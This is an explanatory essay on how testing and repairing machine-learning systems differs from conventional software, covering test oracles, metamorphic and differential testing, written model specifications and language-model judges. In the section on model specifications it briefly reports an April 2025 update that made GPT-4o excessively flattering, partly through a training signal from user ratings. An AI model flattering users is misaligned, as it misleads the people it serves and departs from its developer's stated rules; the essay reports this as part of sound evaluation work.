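# Testing and repairing machine-learning systems, compared with conventional software

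## What changes when software is learned instead of written

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. Software repair means changing the program to remove the errors. Both developed around software that people write line by line, usually with some statement of the intended behaviour. Developers of a machine-learning system instead gather examples, such as radiology images labelled with diagnoses. A training procedure then adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the system's outputs agree with most of the examples, without anyone writing down a rule for telling which scans show cancer.

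A learned system consists of weights fitted to data, which mainly determine its behaviour, and the code that trains and runs it. Such systems read medical scans, steer cars and flag malicious files, and somebody has to find and fix their mistakes. Conventional methods rely on testing software against a specification and correcting faulty lines of code. A learned system has no complete specification, and no line of its code corresponds to a particular behaviour. Researchers have therefore had to rework both testing and repair, and they seem to have put much more work into testing.

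### One wrong comparison, one edit

A function that sets a bus fare can be specified in one sentence: children under 5 travel free, passengers 65 and over pay 6, and everyone else pays 10.

```
def fare(age):
    if age < 5:
        return 0
    if age <= 65:
        return 10
    return 6
```

The second comparison should be `<`. Because of the extra character, a passenger who is exactly 65 pays 10 instead of 6.

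This example illustrates most of the basic vocabulary of testing. A test (strictly, a test case) is an input together with the conditions for running it and the expected outcome, here an age of 65 and a fare of 6. The output of 10 is a failure, or wrong output, and the `<=` is the fault that causes it. The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, a standard reference on software engineering, stresses this distinction because tests reveal failures, while what a programmer removes is a fault. A fault can also remain in a program for years without causing a failure, in this case until a 65-year-old boards the bus. The test oracle is whatever determines whether an output is right. It may be a person, another program or a document, and here it is the table of fares.

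Coverage measures how much of a program a set of tests has exercised. Tests at ages 3, 30 and 70 run every line of the function and take every branch, and they all pass, but the test at 65 exposes the fault. So tests with full coverage can still miss a fault, even in six lines of code.

The programmer then finds the faulty line (fault localisation) and writes a patch, an edit that removes the fault. Regression testing means rerunning the old tests to look for regressions, which are cases that worked before a change and fail after it. Nobody expects any here, because anyone who reads the function can see that, for whole-number ages, the patch changes the output only at 65. The branch for small children and the last line stay the same.

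### The parts of a learned system

A learned system can have faults in more places than conventional software. In their survey of the field, *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), Zhang, Harman and colleagues define a bug as any imperfection in the data, the learning program or the framework that makes the system's behaviour differ from what is required.

The training data may have wrong labels, too few examples of some kinds of input, examples that differ from what the system receives in use, or poisoned examples inserted by an attacker. The training program, the code and settings that turn data into weights, may also be faulty. The programmer may have chosen an unsuitable algorithm, configured a suitable one badly, or made a typing error. They may also have used the wrong loss function, the formula that measures how far outputs are from the labels during training. Training then reduces the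 wrong quantity, often without any crash or warning. Libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, which supply most of the computation, can also contain errors.

Training produces the weights, which can be poor on certain inputs even when every line of code is right, because the training examples did not determine the correct behavior for them. Serving code prepares the finished model's inputs and acts on its outputs. *Testing machine learning based systems* (Riccio, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a self-driving car. One component formats and scales the raw sensor data, the learned models detect pedestrians and lanes, and another component turns their outputs into steering, throttle and brake commands. If the data is scaled differently on the road than in training, good weights will produce bad outputs.

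Riccio and colleagues also point out that some mispredictions are unavoidable, so a robust system should register the uncertainty and take countermeasures. A wrong output from the pedestrian detector is a failure of the detector, but it counts as a failure of the car only if nothing downstream catches it.

A learned system has several parts, so there are several kinds of repair. Training-program repair fixes the code or settings that train a model. For example, a developer finds a learning rate ten times too high, corrects it and trains again. Model repair starts from a trained model and a set of inputs it gets wrong, and produces a changed model that gets them right, either by retraining on better data or by altering the weights directly. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction and classes AutoTrainer, a tool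 for debugging training code, as training-program repair. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because both kinds of repair can involve retraining. It helps to ask whether the training procedure was wrong, or whether it ran as intended and still produced a model that fails on some inputs.

When a learned system performs poorly, often nobody knows at first whether the fault lies in the data, the learning program or the library. Zhang and colleagues observe that low accuracy is typically a joint effect of all three, and errors can grow or cancel as they pass from one to the next.

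### A repair that spreads

A very small learned system might have two inputs, x1 and x2, and two weights, which training has set to 2 and −1. It computes the score 2x1 − x2 and outputs "positive" when the score is above 0 and "negative" otherwise.

Suppose the input (1, 3) should be positive. Its score is 2 − 3 = −1, so the output is wrong. The code multiplies, adds and compares as its author intended, so there is no wrong comparison to correct. The fix must instead change a weight. For example, changing the second weight from −1 to −0.5 gives (1, 3) a score of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is positive.

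The correct label for (1, 3.5) is negative. Before the change it scored −1.5, and the output was right. After the change it scores 2 − 1.75 = 0.25, and the output is wrong, so the repair has removed one failure and introduced another.

The edit adds 0.5 × x2 to every score, so it changes the score of every input whose x2 is not zero, but only some of those inputs get a different output. For positive x1, the output flips from negative to positive wherever x2 is at least 2x1 and less than 4x1. That range runs from 2 up to 4 when x1 is 1, and from 200 up to 400 when x1 is 100. For negative x1, the output flips from positive to negative over a matching range of x2.

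A second weight of −0.6 would have been better than −0.5, because (1, 3) then scores 0.2 and (1, 3.5) scores −0.1, and both outputs are right. But we would only know to prefer −0.6 if (1, 3.5) were already a test. Even this better edit changes the score of (1, 2.5) from −0.5 to 0.5. The positive inputs always fill one side of a straight line, so any pair of weights that makes (1, 1) and (1, 3) positive also makes every point between them positive, including (1, 2.5). If (1, 2.5) should be negative, the two-weight model cannot classify all three inputs correctly.

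In the fare function, a programmer could write an exception for a single age. A model with two weights has no room for such an exception. A network with millions of weights has far more room, and a well-chosen edit to it may change little else. But the larger network is no easier to interpret. An engineer can't tell from the weights which inputs an edit will affect, and has to measure the effects.

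### What the two examples have apart

The fare function had a specification that settled every case. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, compares a similar function, which computes the next calendar date, with a model that decides whether a scan shows cancer. A single wrong output from the date function is a bug, even if nobody fixes it, and nobody would accept a function that is right for only 99 percent of dates. The cancer model has a general aim and many examples, but no set of rules that determines the right output for an arbitrary scan. If such rules existed, there would have been little reason to use machine learning. Kästner advises against the term "model bug" because one wrong prediction is usually no problem in isolation, and prefers to ask whether a model fits its purpose. That seems right as a warning about single errors, but it is less helpful to an engineer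 who wants to fix fifty wrong outputs of the same kind, and "failure" and "fault" are still useful words for that job.

With no specification to satisfy, correctness turns into a rate. Zhang and colleagues define it as a probability,

E(h) = Pr[h(x) = c(x)],

where h(x) is the model's output, c(x) is the true label, and x is a random draw from the operational distribution, the mix of inputs that the system meets in actual use. Nobody can observe that probability directly. Testers estimate it by the share of labelled test inputs that the model gets right, and the estimate is only as good as the match between the test inputs and the real ones. Whether −0.5 was a good repair for the little classifier then depends on how often inputs like (1, 3) turn up compared with inputs like (1, 3.5).

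A high accuracy rate can also hide a serious failure. In an example of Kästner's, one patient in 2,000 has cancer, so a model that always outputs "no cancer" is right for 1,999 of them but misses the one patient it was meant to find.

Learned software also lacks a clear link between each part of the code and a behaviour. In the fare function, each branch handles one group of passengers, so a tester can see from an unused branch which group the tests have left out. The code of a neural network is mostly a sequence of library calls that every input passes through, so code coverage shows almost nothing about which behaviours have been tested. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that a single randomly picked input ran 100 percent of the code in most of the systems they tested, but activated fewer than 10 percent of the neurons, the small computing units that make up a network.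 Developers can influence the learned rules only indirectly, through the training data, the input features and the design of the network.

Training a network twice on the same data usually produces two different networks, whereas the fare function behaves the same each time it is compiled. Some causes are deliberate, such as random starting weights, random order of the examples and random alterations to the training images. Others come from the hardware. Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum can change the result: in ordinary double precision, 10^16 + 1 − 10^16 gives 0, while 10^16 − 10^16 + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors add numbers in whatever order their parallel parts finish, which can vary between runs. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that 1,000 training runs of a small network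 on one machine produced 1,000 different sets of weights. Forcing a fixed order is possible, but it increased the training time from 0.18 to 0.48 seconds.

Networks trained in the same way can differ slightly in behaviour as well as in weights. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) compares 50 training runs of ResNet-50, an image classifier, using the same random seed (the number that fixes all the deliberate randomness) with 50 runs using different seeds. With the seed fixed, the standard deviation of accuracy was still 74 percent as large as with different seeds. This slightly overstates the hardware's share, which is about 55 percent when measured by variance, because variances add and standard deviations do not. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, examined the sources of randomness one at a time and found that each alone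 produces nearly the same variability in final performance, so removing just one has little effect.

The averages hide larger variations. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) cites an earlier finding that implementation factors alone can shift overall accuracy by up to 2.9 percent and accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4 percent. So if a developer corrects some labels, retrains, and sees an old failure disappear, the cause may be the correction or just variation between training runs.

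The table compares the two kinds of software. Its row on false alarms comes from Zhang and colleagues, who attribute false alarms to the difficulty of obtaining a reliable oracle.

| | Conventional program | Learned system |
|---|---|---|
| Source of behaviour | Code that people write | Weights fitted to data, plus the code around them |
| Standard for a right output | Specification | Labelled examples and a general aim |
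| One wrong output | A bug | One error within a rate |
| Places for a fault | Code | Data, training program, libraries, weights, serving code |
| Reach of a small edit | Usually the inputs that run the edited lines | Possibly every input |
| Building twice from the same source | Normally the same behaviour | Often different weights and different errors |
| False alarms among reported failures | Rare | Common |

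### Where the contrast is too neat

The left-hand column fits a bus-fare calculator better than a weather model. Programs that compute an answer nobody knows in advance have always been hard to check, and *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) named this class decades before neural networks were in common use. Rounding that depends on the order of addition has also long been a problem in scientific computing, and the 2024 work on it covers both simulation codes and neural networks.

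Faults in ordinary code can also be hard to pin down. The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* acknowledges that there is, in general, no theoretical criterion for determining which fault caused an observed failure, and that several different changes might remove the failure. Edits to ordinary code can also break distant parts of a program, which is why engineers do regression testing. The idea of correctness as a rate has a precedent in reliability testing, where engineers draw test cases from a statistical profile of how people use the product.

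The other side also exaggerates somewhat. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) states that a learned component can give different outputs in consecutive runs on the same input, and treats this non-determinism as a basic reason that testing is difficult. Kästner replies, in effect, that most models are deterministic once trained, and that the real issue is the lack of a specification, not statistical noise. Kästner has the stronger argument for a classifier with fixed weights. Most of the variation comes from training, though the 2024 measurements also found a small rounding effect when a trained model runs on a graphics processor.

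The differences between learned and written software are narrower than the table suggests, but they are well supported. Developers of a weather model can check whether the code solves its equations even when they don't know the answer, while developers of a cancer classifier have no equations to check against. A programmer who edits a weather model can also usually say which calculation the edit concerns, but no one can say this about a single weight picked out of a million.

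### A short history, and a lopsided count

The first people to test learning software in the ordinary engineering sense tested the training program, which does have a specification. In 2007 Murphy, Kaiser and Arias, in *An Approach to Software Testing of Machine Learning Applications*, found "very little published work" on the subject. They set out to check the ranking programs behind a system that a company had commissioned to rank devices by how likely they were to break down. They said they were checking whether the code did what the algorithms prescribe, not whether the algorithms learned well.

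They found that one version of a program called MartiRank sorted known values wrongly whenever other values were missing. They also found that SVM-Light, a widely available program, produced different models when they shuffled the training data, although in theory the order should make no difference. According to a researcher who knew the program, this happened because SVM-Light took a shortcut, optimising over chunks of the data and stopping once further improvement was small. *Properties of Machine Learning Applications for Use in Metamorphic Testing* (2008), a report from the same university, then catalogued metamorphic relations for learning programs, which are rules about how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way.

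Researchers turned to the trained model itself about ten years later. Pei and colleagues built DeepXplore to search for inputs on which similar networks disagree, ran it on 15 networks for tasks such as driving, image recognition and malware detection, and found thousands of wrong outputs. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left on a photograph of a road but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. More work on coverage for neural networks followed. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) dates the start of this work to 2017, and a hand search of seven software-engineering venues up to April 2025 found 44 papers on the topic.

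By the middle of 2019, Zhang and colleagues had collected 144 papers on testing machine learning, 85 percent of them from 2016 or later. The rise therefore began slightly before DeepXplore, which was a landmark but not the only cause. Around 120 of the papers dealt with supervised learning, where every training example carries a label, and just one tested reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions.

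For repair, the nearest equivalent is the collection of 36 approaches to fixing trained models that You and colleagues published in December 2025. Of these, 11 retrain the whole model, 11 work on particular layers or on the structure, and 14 adjust individual neurons. You and colleagues compared 16 of the approaches experimentally. They excluded one because it was too old and 19 because the code was not available or they could not reproduce or adapt the method.

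The four-to-one ratio of 144 testing papers to 36 repair methods means very little. Zhang and colleagues counted papers, including general discussions and datasets, while You and colleagues counted methods. Zhang and colleagues found 94 of their papers by following citations and writing to the researchers they had found, whereas You and colleagues describe a keyword search followed by a manual check. The repair count also deliberately excludes repair of training programs, methods aimed at unfairness or at backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training), and the new training algorithms with which machine-learning researchers improve models every year without calling it repair. These differences make repair look smaller than it is relative to testing. The dates have the opposite effect, because the testing count stops six years earlier.

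The 70 studies that Riccio and colleagues gathered in 2020 make a somewhat fairer comparison. They cover only functional testing, which checks whether a system does its job and so is closer to the wrong predictions that You and colleagues considered. Testing studies still outnumber repair studies by about two to one, even though they had five fewer years to accumulate.

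## Deciding whether an output is wrong

Testing or repairing a system requires some way to tell wrong outputs from right ones. Testers could use the table of fares to check the bus-fare function. The cancer model has no equivalent, because developers usually train a model when they cannot write down the right answers. Testers call this the oracle problem. The programs that Weyuker called non-testable in 1982 had the same problem.

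Testers therefore use substitutes that are sometimes wrong. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes two kinds of mistake: a miss, where the tester believes the program passed although it did something wrong, and a false alarm, where the tester believes it failed although it behaved properly. The substitutes differ in how often they lead to each mistake and in how much human work they need per output, with human labels needing the most.

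### Human labels

A tester can ask a person who knows the subject whether an output is wrong. People can notice errors that nobody defined beforehand, and the cheaper methods are much worse at this.

Labelling test inputs takes a lot of work. Terragni (2026) argues in *From Untestable to Testable* that language models are so sensitive to wording, and their failures so sparse, that testers often need millions of inputs to gain real confidence. Teams that build on a ready-made language model usually have no labelled examples left over from training, because they did not train it. Testers can save work by labelling only the inputs on which the model seems unsure. DeepGini, a tool that Marijan and Gotlieb describe, picks inputs for which the model gives similar probabilities to every class. The tester still has to run the model on every input first, and DeepGini will miss inputs on which the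 model is confidently wrong.

Labels also contain errors, and these matter more as the model improves. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier is wrong on 2 percent of 10,000 scans, the labels are wrong on 3 percent, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. The classifier disagrees with the label on 488 scans. The label is wrong on 294 of these, so about 60 percent of the apparent failures are false alarms. Another six real failures go unnoticed because the label contains the same mistake.

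Sometimes there is no single right label. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (Seca, 2021) gives the example of a model that has to name the most salient object in a picture of a bucket of oranges. "Bucket" and "oranges" are both defensible, but if the dataset has one label per image, one of them counts as a failure. Seca's remedy is to merge classes that mean the same thing. When one class contains another, as a car contains its wheels, the two can go into a hierarchy.

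Quality is even harder to judge. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators rated how comprehensive language models' reasoning was on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. An average of three such ratings is a weak standard to test against. Agreement was strong among the three people who labelled 997 responses for *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether language models respect the norms of research integrity. They used a shared decision rubric, which may explain part of the difference.

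Human labels are the right choice when a wrong output would have serious consequences and there are few outputs to check. Testers also need at least a few hundred human labels to find out how far they can trust any cheaper oracle.

### Comparing models with each other

In differential testing, the tester gives the same input to several systems built for the same task and looks for disagreement. The other systems serve as a pseudo-oracle for the one being tested. If two systems give incompatible answers, at least one is wrong, so the tester can detect an error without knowing the right answer. DeepXplore found thousands of wrong outputs this way.

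With more than two models, a tester can measure the disagreement and inspect the worst cases first. Seca describes work by Liem and Panichella that uses entropy,

H = −Σ p_k log2 p_k,

where p_k is the share of models that output class k. If four models all output "cat", H is 0. If two output "cat" and two output "dog", H is 1. Liem and Panichella found that high-entropy images often had ambiguous labels or were hard to model, so the same comparison also turns up faults in the labels.

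The comparison can also test the deep-learning libraries that models run on. CRADLE, another tool in Seca's review, compares predictions across different libraries. A discrepancy may come from a fault in one library or from an inconsistent label, and a person has to decide which. A successor, Audee, found 26 previously unknown bugs in deep-learning frameworks.

Differential testing misses every mistake that the systems share. Suppose models A and B are each wrong on 50 of 1,000 inputs. If their errors never fall on the same input, the comparison exposes all 50 of A's failures. If they give the same wrong answer on 40 inputs and their other errors fall on different inputs, the comparison flags only 20 inputs, ten where A is wrong and ten where B is.

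Shared mistakes are a real possibility. Marijan and Gotlieb cite Knight and Leveson's 1986 finding that separately written versions of a conventional program can contain the same errors. Models trained on overlapping data probably have more in common than programs by different authors, since a wrong label in both training sets can cause both models to make the same error. Differential testing is most useful when a second system already exists and has a different origin. It also suits a change of library or hardware, where the outputs should stay the same and almost any difference is suspicious.

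### Relations between outputs

Metamorphic testing needs only one model. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed it in 1998 for programs without an oracle. The tester checks metamorphic relations, which are rules about how outputs for related inputs should compare. For example, a program that squares numbers should return the same result for a number and its negative, and the tester can check this without knowing the correct square.

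Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a metamorphic relation as an implication,

R_i(x1, …, xn) ⇒ R_o(f(x1), …, f(xn)), with n ≥ 2.

Here f is the system under test, R_i is a relation between inputs and R_o is a relation between the corresponding outputs. A test starts from a source input x1, transforms it into a follow-up input x2 so that R_i holds, runs the system on both, and reports a failure if R_o does not hold. Generating source inputs is a separate problem, finding inputs on which the model fails.

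For a driving model that outputs a steering angle, R_i might be "x2 is x1 with the brightness reduced by 10 percent", and R_o might be |f(x1) − f(x2)| ≤ 2 degrees. R_o includes a tolerance because tiny differences in the angle don't matter. According to Seca, Murphy and colleagues proposed oracles of this kind, which accept outputs that are "close enough". The driving network in DeepXplore violated a relation like this when it turned the other way on a darker photograph.

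For text, R_i can be "x2 is a paraphrase of x1" and R_o can be f(x1) = f(x2). Cho and colleagues used these relations to test GPT-4 on deciding whether one statement follows from another. GPT-4 answered that the original text left open whether a man was performing, but that a paraphrase implied he was. One of the answers had to be wrong. The first was right, since the man might have been playing at home, but the test could detect the error without knowing which answer was right.

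#### When the relation is false

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary condition of correctness, so any violation indicates a fault. This works for squares but less well for language, where a plausible relation can be false.

A test can report a failure when the model is right, because the relation being tested is wrong. For example, a test might check that replacing a word with a synonym leaves the sentiment unchanged. If a system that scores reviews from 0 to 10 gives "The movie was great" an 8 and "The movie was superb" a 9, the test reports a failure. But "superb" is stronger praise than "great", so a higher score is reasonable. The same relation would have held if the system had output only "positive", "neutral" or "negative". Similar problems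 occur with images. Rotating a handwritten digit by a small angle should not change its label, but rotating a 6 by 180 degrees makes it a 9.

Seca distinguishes necessary properties of an algorithm, whose violation suggests a fault, from properties that users only expect. A violated expectation is still useful information, but a person has to decide whether to change the model or the expectation.

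#### Half a million tests

Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations for language tasks. They built a tool called LLMorph that implements 36 of the relations, and used it to run 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, which are all old models now. The tests covered question answering, sentiment analysis, deciding whether one statement follows from another, and naming the relationship between two entities in a text.

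On average, the models violated the relations in 18 percent of tests, and the rate for individual relations ranged from 0 to 80 percent. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, 14 percent. Cho and colleagues inspected more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62 percent to be real failures and the other 38 percent to be false alarms. *LLMORPH* (2026), a shorter description of the tool, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0 to 70 percent depending on the relation and the task.

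The true share among all the alarms could be higher or lower than 62 percent, because Cho and colleagues sampled three violations from each combination of model, task and relation. A relation that produced thousands of alarms therefore counted no more than one that produced a handful. The 38 percent is a share of alarms, so it is not a false-positive rate in the usual statistical sense, which is a share of the good outputs.

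Transforming the input was the most common cause of false alarms. One relation, meant to introduce a harmless misspelling, changed "capital" to "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile. Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. LLMorph uses a small language model to score how similar two answers are, and the scores often failed to reflect that two ways of saying "unknown" meant the same thing. Terragni points out that the similarity score becomes part of the oracle, so the oracle inherits its errors.

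Because the test data had labels, Cho and colleagues could also check what the relations missed. In about 27 percent of tests the model's answer to the source input was wrong by the label, yet the relation held. In about 10 percent the answer was wrong and the relation failed. So the relations missed nearly three quarters of the wrong source answers, mostly, it seems, because a model that misunderstands a question tends to misunderstand its paraphrase in the same way. A model that always answers "neutral" would pass every paraphrase test. (The labels were not perfect either. They counted most answers about relationships between entities as wrong, probably because a text can support several relationships and the dataset lists one.)

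In another 11 percent of tests, the source answer was right but the relation did not hold. Cho and colleagues count these as failures that checking against the labels missed, usually in the answer to the follow-up input. Some must be false alarms, given the results of the manual inspection.

Cho and colleagues also ran the failing tests nine more times. Of these tests, 62 percent failed in at least six of the ten runs, and 28 percent failed in all ten. They conclude that inconsistency between runs is not a major concern. That conclusion seems a little generous, since more than a third of the tests passed in at least half of the runs.

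Metamorphic relations are a good choice when inputs are plentiful, labels are scarce and somebody can state a relation that holds. Terragni recommends starting with five to ten relations specific to the system and tracking the failure rate whenever the model or the prompt changes. False alarms matter less when the rate is tracked this way, because a roughly constant number of them doesn't hide an increase in failures.

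### Written specifications for language models

None of these methods helps much with a question like "should the model have refused this request?" The answer depends on policy, so developers have started to write the policy down. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic has written a set of principles it calls a constitution. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report, the constitution guides how Anthropic's models behave and makes the values behind them more transparent.

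OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the several kinds of guidance the Model Spec contains. Hard rules are limits that no user or developer can override. Defaults apply until someone gives a different instruction. Decision rubrics list considerations to weigh in grey areas, and short examples show a compliant response beside a violation. Like a test oracle, the published guidance is partly meant to let people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature.

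A clause in a specification like the Model Spec is much harder to check than an assertion, the line of test code that compares an output with an expected value. A computer can evaluate `fare(65) == 6` without knowing what a fare is. One clause of the Model Spec requires the model to follow all applicable instructions except those that conflict with an instruction of higher authority. To check it, somebody has to work out which instructions apply, who gave them, whether they conflict and whether the response follows them. Whether a response is wrong can also depend on the conversation. An insulting reply normally breaks a default against abuse, but it is usually fine if the user asked for a roast.

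*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI turns clauses of its Model Spec into tests. The suite has 596 prompts for 225 clauses, and each prompt has a short rubric that defines compliance. In one test, a developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three to choose from. Only a single haiku passes. The rubric turns a vague clause into something close to an assertion, but only for that prompt.

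GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, then grades each response from 1 to 7 five times. A response counts as compliant if its median grade is 6 or 7. Measured compliance rose from 72 percent for GPT-4o to 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87 percent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Some caution is warranted because GPT-5 Thinking graded its own answers and scored highest. Guo and Wolfe also advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such conversations occur.

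They also checked the rubrics against example responses that people had labelled. When the grader's result differed from the label, reviewers found errors in the rubric, in the grader's interpretation of it, or in the label itself. An engineer therefore has to rule out all three before attributing a failed test of this kind to the model.

A model may also break a rule that its developer has written down. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged this. OpenAI traced the change partly to an added training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *SpecEval* (2025) uses the episode to illustrate the gap between developers' written rules and their models' behavior. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds significant gaps in the evidence available to outsiders about how models behave and what processes developers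 follow.

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the update also retired much of the detailed style guidance. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the structure changed because more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover.

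Guiding a model by values rather than rules may well produce better behaviour, but it probably makes testing harder, since a tester can more easily check whether an output follows a formatting rule than whether it shows care. Examples of borderline cases would help. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the spec's new examples have overdetermined answers and don't show what to do in difficult cases. A test built from such an example would catch only a model that fails badly.

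Whether an output is wrong sometimes depends on a decision about how the system should behave. A written specification is worth using in those cases, but a person or a model still has to apply it to each output.

### Language models as judges

A judge model is a language model that receives an output, along with a question, a rubric or a competing output, and returns a verdict. It costs far less than a person and can read free text, so it has become the usual way to evaluate language models. It can detect anything that its prompt describes and that it can recognise. How useful its verdicts are depends on its error rates and on how common failures are.

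Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 2 percent are wrong, and the judge flags 90 percent of the wrong outputs and 5 percent of the correct ones.

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Good | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms are real, about 27 percent. Good outputs outnumber failures by 49 to one, so wrongly flagging a small share of them produces more alarms than catching most of the failures. If 20 percent of outputs were wrong, the same judge would raise 220 alarms, and 82 percent of them would be real. For the 2 percent system, catching every failure would raise the share of real alarms only to 29 percent, while wrongly flagging 1 percent of good outputs instead of 5 percent would raise it to 65 percent.

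The judge's count is also a poor estimate of the failure rate, since it flags 6.7 percent of outputs when 2 percent are wrong. If the tester knows the error rates, this is easy to correct. Let q be the share of outputs flagged, s the share of failures caught and f the share of good outputs wrongly flagged. The true failure rate is then

p = (q − f) / (s − f) = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) = 0.02.

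When failures are rare, a small error in f can cause a large relative error in the corrected rate. If the tester believes f is 6 percent when it is really 5, the formula gives 0.8 percent, less than half the true rate, even with no sampling error.

#### How reliable judges are

Researchers often report how often a judge agrees with people. In the example the judge is right on 949 of 1,000 outputs, or 94.9 percent. A useless judge that passes everything would be right on 98 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

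κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each side uses each label. The useless judge gets a kappa of 0, and the one in the example gets about 0.4.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments. They used three sets of questions, including MT-Bench, where people recorded which of two answers they preferred, and JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. They also measured position bias by presenting every pair of answers in both orders and calculating how far the share of wins for the answer shown first was from one half. Here are five of the judges.

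| Judge | Agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.083 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.057 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.192 |

On MT-Bench, kappa was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute this to chance agreement, which they take to be about one third. But with a chance level of one third, 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, not 0.48. Much of the gap probably comes from ties rather than chance, because their agreement figure leaves out the pairs that people called equal. The kappas are still moderate, so the warning about raw agreement stands.

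The ranking of judges depends heavily on the task. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A consistent judge can also be biased, since one that always preferred the first answer would be perfectly consistent. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when asked again, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, but had the worst position bias of all the judges. Testers can easily counter this bias by showing each pair of answers in both orders. The judges showed little bias towards longer answers, which had been an earlier concern. The experiment switched off step-by-step reasoning in the judges that had it, so those models might do better in normal use.

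Judges do well when the question is narrow. In *SciIntBench*, GPT-5.5 matched the majority of three people on 90.8 percent of responses, with a kappa of 0.857, and Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better on the responses for which it returned a valid verdict. In the legal study, three judges matched 96 to 98 percent of the human labels for whether something occurred. But their scores for comprehensiveness correlated with the average human score at only 0.16 to 0.33, partly because the human scores were themselves unreliable, as the annotators barely agreed with each other.

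The direction of the errors varies too. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests language models against human rights, found that Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged good answers. Fanar missed about 20 violations for every good answer it flagged with one prompt, and five for every one after the prompt included worked examples. ChatGPT tended to make the opposite error. In *The RAT* (2026), a judge of question-answering systems approved many wrong answers, which made the systems look more successful than they were. Even a large number of its verdicts could not replace a modest number of human labels. A tester therefore has to measure s and f on human-labelled outputs from the system being tested, and measure them again after changing the judge or its prompt.

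#### Adding a second judge

Two judges with the error rates of the worked example could be combined so that an alarm requires both. If their errors were independent, they would catch about 16 of the 20 failures and wrongly flag two or three good outputs, so about 87 percent of the alarms would be real. If their errors were identical, the second judge would change nothing, and only 27 percent of the alarms would be real. Differential testing likewise misses errors that the compared systems share. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore treats the correlation between judges' errors as a part of reliability separate from accuracy. The legal study gives some reason to expect correlated errors, because its judges agreed with each other (alpha 0.41) much more than the annotators agreed with each other, but only weakly with the annotators' average.

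A judge is better used to filter outputs for human review than to make the final decision. In the worked example, a person who reads only the 67 flagged outputs, about a fifteenth of the total, finds 18 of the 20 failures. The other two are among the 933 outputs that the judge passed, and someone reading those at random would have to read about 300, on average, to find one.

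## Finding inputs on which the model fails

Testing requires choosing inputs as well as checking outputs. Developers of conventional software often use a program to choose the inputs. A random fuzzer runs the software on huge numbers of random or randomly altered inputs until it crashes. A search-based generator scores each input by how close it came to a goal, such as reaching an untested branch, then alters the best inputs and tries again. Symbolic execution collects the conditions along a path through the code and uses a solver to compute an input that meets them all. Pei and colleagues describe a fault that appears only when the input is one particular 32-bit number. A random fuzzer would need about four billion attempts on average to hit it, while a solver can compute it from the condition in the code.

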